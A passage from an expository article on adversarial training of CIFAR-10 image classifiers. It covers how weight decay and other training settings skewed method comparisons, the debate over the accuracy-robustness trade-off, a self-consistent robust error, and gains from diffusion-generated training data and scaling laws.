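Both follow-up papers tried to use angles better. Xu and colleagues kept the ordinary scores and added an angular loss, which raised the ResNet-18 from 50.06% to 50.60% under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues penalised the angle between an adversarial image's features and its class vector, and also spread the class vectors apart. Their network reached 64.01% under 20 steps of PGD but 52.69% under AutoAttack, below plain TRADES. *Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) reports that changes in angle account for most of an attack's effect in hyperbolic networks, which place features in a curved space. Training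 on attacks that maximise these changes brings only modest gains. Attacks do seem to act on angles, but nobody has yet used this to make networks much more robust.

### Why papers disagreed about TRADES

A one-point gain is meaningful only if both networks were trained with the same settings, and in 2020 they often weren't. Pang gives an example in the slides *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*. The original TRADES paper found that TRADES beat PGD-based training. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found the opposite in 2020, and later that year Sven Gowal and colleagues again found that TRADES was better.

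Rice and colleagues had studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while still rising on training data. They showed that PGD-based training could match nearly all later methods if it was stopped early. But early stopping couldn't explain the reversal, because the TRADES code already stopped training one epoch (one pass through the training data) after lowering the learning rate. The difference was in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every update. The original TRADES paper had used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for both methods, and Gowal and colleagues had used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for both. Rice and colleagues had compared PGD-based training at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ with TRADES at $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

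In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected the training settings of 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of $1 \times 10^{-4}$, nine used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and eight used $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. The group's own center-loss paper was among the four with the lowest weight decay, which may partly explain its low ranking on RobustBench.

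### Changing one setting at a time

Pang and colleagues started from PGD-based training with a perturbation limit of 8/255, batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and 110 epochs. They then changed one setting at a time and kept the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD. Most results come from single runs. When they repeated one configuration with five random seeds, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and for another configuration it was 0.24, so differences of a few tenths are weak evidence that one setting is better.

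These are the results for a ResNet-18:

| Change | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| Stop each training attack soon after it succeeds | 86.52% | 46.60% |
| Warm up the learning rate over 10 epochs | 82.45% | 48.26% |
| Warm up the perturbation limit over 10 epochs | 82.64% | 48.44% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 82.73% | 49.20% |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | 83.20% | 44.04% |
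| Evaluation mode for batch normalisation | 83.48% | 48.75% |

Cutting the training attacks short gains 4 points of clean accuracy and loses about 2 points of robust accuracy. 10-step PGD, a weaker test, understates that loss at only 0.9 points. Warm-up, which gradually increases the learning rate or the perturbation limit from zero, makes no real difference. Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct class somewhat below 1. It helps a little, up to a smoothing level of about 0.3, but it can also cause gradient masking, so Pang and colleagues advise testing it carefully.

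Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch and also updates a running average for use at test time. If the network stays in this mode during PGD, the intermediate adversarial images from every step affect the running average. Using evaluation mode during PGD avoids this. Across six architectures, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

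Batches of 128 images worked best. On WRN-34-10, batches of 512 reduced accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but also quadrupling the learning rate raised it to 55.49%. Larger batches later worked better when training sets included millions of generated images. Replacing the usual activation function, ReLU, with a smooth version called Softplus raised PGD accuracy on the ResNet-18 from 53.58% to 54.30%. The benefit was smaller on wide networks.

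Weight decay had the largest effect of all. On WRN-34-10:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

The paper's headline claim, that a slightly different weight decay can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points, holds under PGD, where the difference is 7.15 points, but not under AutoAttack, where it is 5.76. A factor of five is somewhat more than "slightly" suggests, though all three values were in common use. Clean accuracy barely changes, so tuning weight decay on unaltered images would have given no reason to prefer one value to another.

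Overfitting explains part of the effect. Networks with less weight decay learn faster at first, and their robust accuracy starts to fall sooner. But when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate early, just before that decline, these networks still ended up less robust. Plots of the decision boundary suggest that a higher weight decay leaves more space between the images and the boundary.

### How settings hide or imitate a benefit

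With the figures above, a method with no effect would score 3.5 points higher than its baseline under AutoAttack if it were trained with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and the baseline with $2 \times 10^{-4}$. If the values were swapped, a method that added 3 points would appear worse than its baseline. Either error is larger than the AutoAttack gain from hypersphere embedding.

Pang and colleagues reproduced the earlier disagreement within a single paper by re-running TRADES with different weight decays. On WRN-34-20 with evaluation mode, PGD-based training with a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ scored 53.14% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored below that at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, with 50.59%, but above it at $5 \times 10^{-4}$, with 54.39%. Across their six comparisons, the higher weight decay raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The paper's text gives the gain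 as about 4 points, which fits only the best case. TRADES had been published the year before, and its 54.39% was the best result at the time for CIFAR-10 without extra data. In April 2026 RobustBench still ranked this network one place above the hypersphere-embedding network, at 53.74%, and four places above Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, at 53.42%.

The higher weight decay also helped two faster forms of adversarial training, FastAT and FreeAT, but only by 1.1 and 1.4 points. These runs lasted only 15 and 24 epochs, which probably left less time for overfitting.

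For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend batches of 128, SGD with momentum, a weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, evaluation mode while crafting the adversarial examples, and an architecture with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They consider warm-up unnecessary and say label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 and smooth activations may help. Of all these settings, weight decay has by far the strongest support. The benefits are not additive. On WRN-34-10, Softplus and label smoothing of 0.1 together raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 53.01%, but adding evaluation mode lowered it to 52.21%.

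### What later work kept and revised

Later papers on adversarial training mostly kept that value or used a higher one. Gowal and colleagues also used $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but with a different smooth activation, Swish. Xu and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for their ResNet-18 and $7 \times 10^{-4}$ for their wide networks. Fakorede and colleagues kept $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for a wide network but used $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$, seven times as much, for a ResNet-18. Xu's and Fakorede's teams also kept batches of 128. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) took the same approach to one-step training.

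The best weight decay can be very different under another threat model. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) reports how weight decay affects black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, which an attacker crafts on a different network. For a single network, accuracy under transfer attacks was 41% at a weight decay of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0% at $5 \times 10^{-4}$, while clean accuracy rose from 87% to 95%. Clean accuracy that high suggests ordinary training, in which case the result doesn't contradict the recipe for adversarial training. The paper's search for good settings ended at a weight decay of about $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with batches of 1,024 for the single network, and about $5 \times 10^{-3}$ with batches of 32 for one of the ensembles.

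## Robustness against accuracy: a new robust error and generated training data

The most robust network in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* classified 86.43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an ordinary network gets about 95%. Pang's next two papers on adversarial training narrowed that gap. One changed the definition of robust error, and the other added millions of generated images to the training set.

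### Is the trade-off inherent?

TRADES treats accuracy and robustness as competing goals. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case where no training method can avoid the conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean 0.03 towards the correct label and noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can move all their means to 0.03 towards the wrong label, and the accuracy of the average drops below 1%.

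Every highly accurate classifier has this weakness. The strong feature is misleading on 5 inputs in 100, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those right, which it can only do by relying on the weak features over the strong one. An attacked input usually looks exactly like one of those 5, but its strong feature is correct. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of such inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both standard and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution.

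Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, including TRADES first author Hongyang Zhang, replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image sets are different. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031.

They then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. If any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An image that an attacker moves by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106.

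The argument's weak point is that the proof needs every image that could belong to each class, while the measurements cover only the images in the data set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They blame the trade-off on current training methods, which left large gaps between training and test accuracy in their experiments.

The two results are compatible. The classes in the example by Tsipras and colleagues overlap because Gaussian noise is unbounded, whereas CIFAR-10's classes seem to be well separated. So the trade-off at 8/255 is probably not inherent for most CIFAR-10 images, although a classifier that avoids it could still be very hard to learn.

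### The self-consistent robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, traced part of the trade-off to the way researchers define robust error. Let $p(\cdot|x)$ be the true label probabilities for an image $x$, and $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ the network's predictions. In terms of probabilities, the usual robust error is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big),$$

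where $x'$ ranges over all permitted versions of $x$. This compares the prediction at $x'$ with the truth at $x$, so it asks for the same prediction everywhere within the limit. The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares both at the same point:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

Take a picture that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, and suppose that the true probability of "cat" falls to 0.6 at the edge of the permitted region. A perfect network predicts 0.6 there. The usual definition compares this with 0.9 and gives an error of

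$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The self-consistent error is zero. For a network that predicts 0.9 everywhere in the region, the usual error is zero and the self-consistent error is about 0.31. By the usual definition, then, the perfect network is worse than one that ignores a real change in the image.

The true probabilities always minimise the self-consistent error, so with unlimited data the most accurate network is also the most robust. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains when data are limited.

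### A loss for training

Nobody can minimise the new error directly, because that would require knowing how the true probabilities change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these changes with generative models, but the estimates were too noisy. Instead they replaced the KL divergence with a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality:

$$D\big(p(\cdot|x'), p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big) \le D\big(p(\cdot|x'), p(\cdot|x)\big) + D\big(p(\cdot|x), p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

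The last term is what the usual robust error measures. Taking the maximum over $x'$ and averaging over images gives

$$|\mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{usual}} - C| \;\le\; \mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{SCORE}} \;\le\; \mathcal{R}^D_{\mathrm{usual}} + C,$$

where $C$ is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the limit. The upper bound means that reducing the usual error also limits the new one. The lower bound means that the usual error should not go all the way to zero, because the self-consistent error would then be at least $C$.

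This may explain robust overfitting. In a one-dimensional toy problem with $C \approx 0.12$, both errors fell at first, but once the usual error dropped below about 0.12, the self-consistent error started to rise.

Training with unsquared distances worked poorly, probably because their gradients don't grow for images the network hasn't learned yet. Pang and colleagues showed that a similar bound holds for squared distances and chose the squared error, $\|P-Q\|_2^2$. The final method makes only a small change to adversarial training, replacing KL divergence in the loss with squared error.

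| Training on CIFAR-10 | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-based | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-based | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| WRN-28-10, 1M generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10, 1M generated images | Squared error | 88.10% | 61.51% |

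The ResNet-18 figures are averages over five runs. The squared error adds 1 point of robust accuracy to PGD-based training and 2 points of clean accuracy to TRADES. In the last pair, the KL result comes from Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), who trained for twice as many epochs with batches twice as large, so the squared error did better with less computation. However, the 61.51% came from a good run, and the average for the same setting was 61.11%, with 87.89% clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues also had a version with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. That version reached 87.33% clean accuracy, so the squared error's gain over it is less than 1 point.

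### Do the true labels change within 8/255?

One objection is that the new definition solves a problem that rarely occurs, because a change of 8 levels per pixel value hardly ever turns a cat into a dog. Pang and colleagues partly agree, and assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the permitted region, as in the example, where "cat" still leads at 0.6. Under this assumption, the two definitions differ only in the probabilities that the network should learn. Both give the same robust accuracy, which depends only on labels, so AutoAttack remains a suitable test.

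Nobody can calculate $C$ for CIFAR-10, so how much the true probabilities change is unknown. These probabilities are hard even to define for altered images, which don't occur in the data. The natural interpretation is how often people would choose each label.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on that in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which their most robust network failed under AutoAttack, and asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to classify the altered versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the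 network.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, and some of the pictures, only 32 pixels wide, were hard to recognise even before the attack. Still, their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Perturbations of up to 8/255 seem to change the labels of a minority of images, and presumably change the probabilities for more.

A stronger objection is that the training method makes no use of these changes. The squared-error loss still compares the prediction at $x'$ with the label of the original image or, in TRADES, with the network's own prediction for that image, so it still favours constant predictions. Squared error has a maximum of 2, whereas the KL divergence has none, so with squared error a few very hard images cannot dominate training. This could explain the improvement without the new definition, and the experiments don't separate the two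 explanations.

### Training on images from a better diffusion model

The 1 million generated images in that work came from DDPM, a diffusion model from 2020. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 model whose images are statistically closer to real ones. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the distribution of generated images is closer to that of real images. On CIFAR-10, the DDPM images had an FID of 3.28 and the EDM images 1.82, though people can't see the difference.

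The EDM generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It is class-conditional, meaning that it generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. For the 1-million set, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring 20% of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

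They then trained with TRADES in its original form, with the KL divergence and $\beta = 5$. Each batch was 30% original and 70% generated images when the generated set had 1 million images, and 20% original and 80% generated when it had more. An epoch was always 50,000 images, so a larger generated set added variety without making epochs longer. A 400-epoch run with 1 million generated images uses each original image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times.

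The largest network, a WRN-70-16 with 50 million generated images, reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. Both robust accuracies were records, even compared with networks that used extra real photographs. Training for 2,000 epochs takes about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs, at about 10 minutes per epoch.

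Quantity had a large effect. These are WRN-28-10 networks after 400 epochs:

| Generated images | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 9 points by the end of training, but adding 500,000 of them eliminates this drop. The result is consistent with both the common view that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust learning and the explanation based on $C$. The lower bound predicts problems when the training loss approaches zero, as it does without generated images, and the extra images keep the loss higher.

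Beyond 1 million images, more data helps little unless training also lasts longer. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. With 5 million images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 also raised robust accuracy, from 63.90% to 65.50%.

The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. When EDM took 5 sampling steps, the FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was 57.78%. With 20 steps, the FID was 1.82 and robust accuracy was 63.35%. Even the 5-step images raised robust accuracy by more than 3 points compared with using no generated images.

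### What the gain came from

With 1 million images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs, the 2023 networks beat the 2022 ones by 1.8 points in robust accuracy at both network sizes. But the loss had changed as well as the images. Other experiments by Wang and colleagues help to separate the causes. All these networks are WRN-28-10s:

| Source of the 1 million images | Loss | FID | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
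| DDPM (2022 paper) | Squared error | 3.28 | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| Older diffusion model, EDM's sampler | KL | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% |
| EDM, unconditional | KL | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| EDM, class-conditional | KL | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so changing the loss made almost no difference when the images were of similar quality. About half of the 1.8 points came with the better unconditional images and the other half with class conditioning, which lowers the FID only slightly but probably gives more reliable labels. Without it, a classifier has to label each image, and its mistakes end up in the training data. Most of these figures come from single runs, but both gains are much larger than the standard deviation of 0.12 points that Wang and colleagues measured over five runs.

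The advantage was greater at the largest scale. Gowal and colleagues (2021) set the previous record without extra photographs, 66.11%, using 100 million DDPM images. With the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs, the network trained on EDM images beat that record by 4.58 points using only 50 million images. Long training runs seem to help more when the generated images are better.

Generated data also reduced the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. The best WRN-28-10 reached 92.44% clean accuracy, about 2.3 points below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for the same network with ordinary training. The gap was about 8 points in the first experiments by Mądry's team. Ordinary training might also benefit from generated images, so the true gap could be larger. The smaller gap supports Yang and colleagues' view that much of the trade-off came from the training methods. Some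 of the trade-off remains. With 1 million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising $\beta$ to 8 lowered both.

### Scaling further

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss to

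$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{M^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $M$ is the number of training images, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become, and better images reduce it.

According to the fit, the network with 70.69% robust accuracy was too large for its computing budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. With a larger budget and 300 million unique generated images, a WRN-94-16 reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

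The same formula predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every altered image that the network got right. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed.

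That network was still first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in April 2026:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| *Robust Principles*, modified WRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
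| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

MeanSparse is an operation that its developers add to a network after training. It raises the AutoAttack score, but under an adaptive attack that bypasses the operation, the modified network is slightly less robust than the original. The same happened when they added it to the fourth network in the table and to Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network. The two networks from Pang's 2022 paper rank 20th and 27th. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranks the 2023 network first, with 42.67%.

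The latest work also uses the diffusion model's internal activations to train the classifier. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) feed a slightly noisy copy of each training image to a frozen diffusion model and record these activations. They then train the classifier so that its features for the adversarial version of the image, after a small learned conversion, point in a similar direction to the activations. In their experiments, this raised the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues from 67.31% to 67.86% robust accuracy and from 92.44% to 93.17% clean accuracy. A vision transformer, a different type of network, rose from 71.31% to 72.03% robust accuracy with 50 million generated images. Without generated images, a WRN-34-10 gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

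Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data helps. They found that a network trained on generated images needs fewer dimensions of its feature space to classify well, perhaps because such images are easier to classify than real ones. The earlier ablations only partly support their suggestion about image quality, since poor images added more than 3 points of robust accuracy but better ones added another 5.6.
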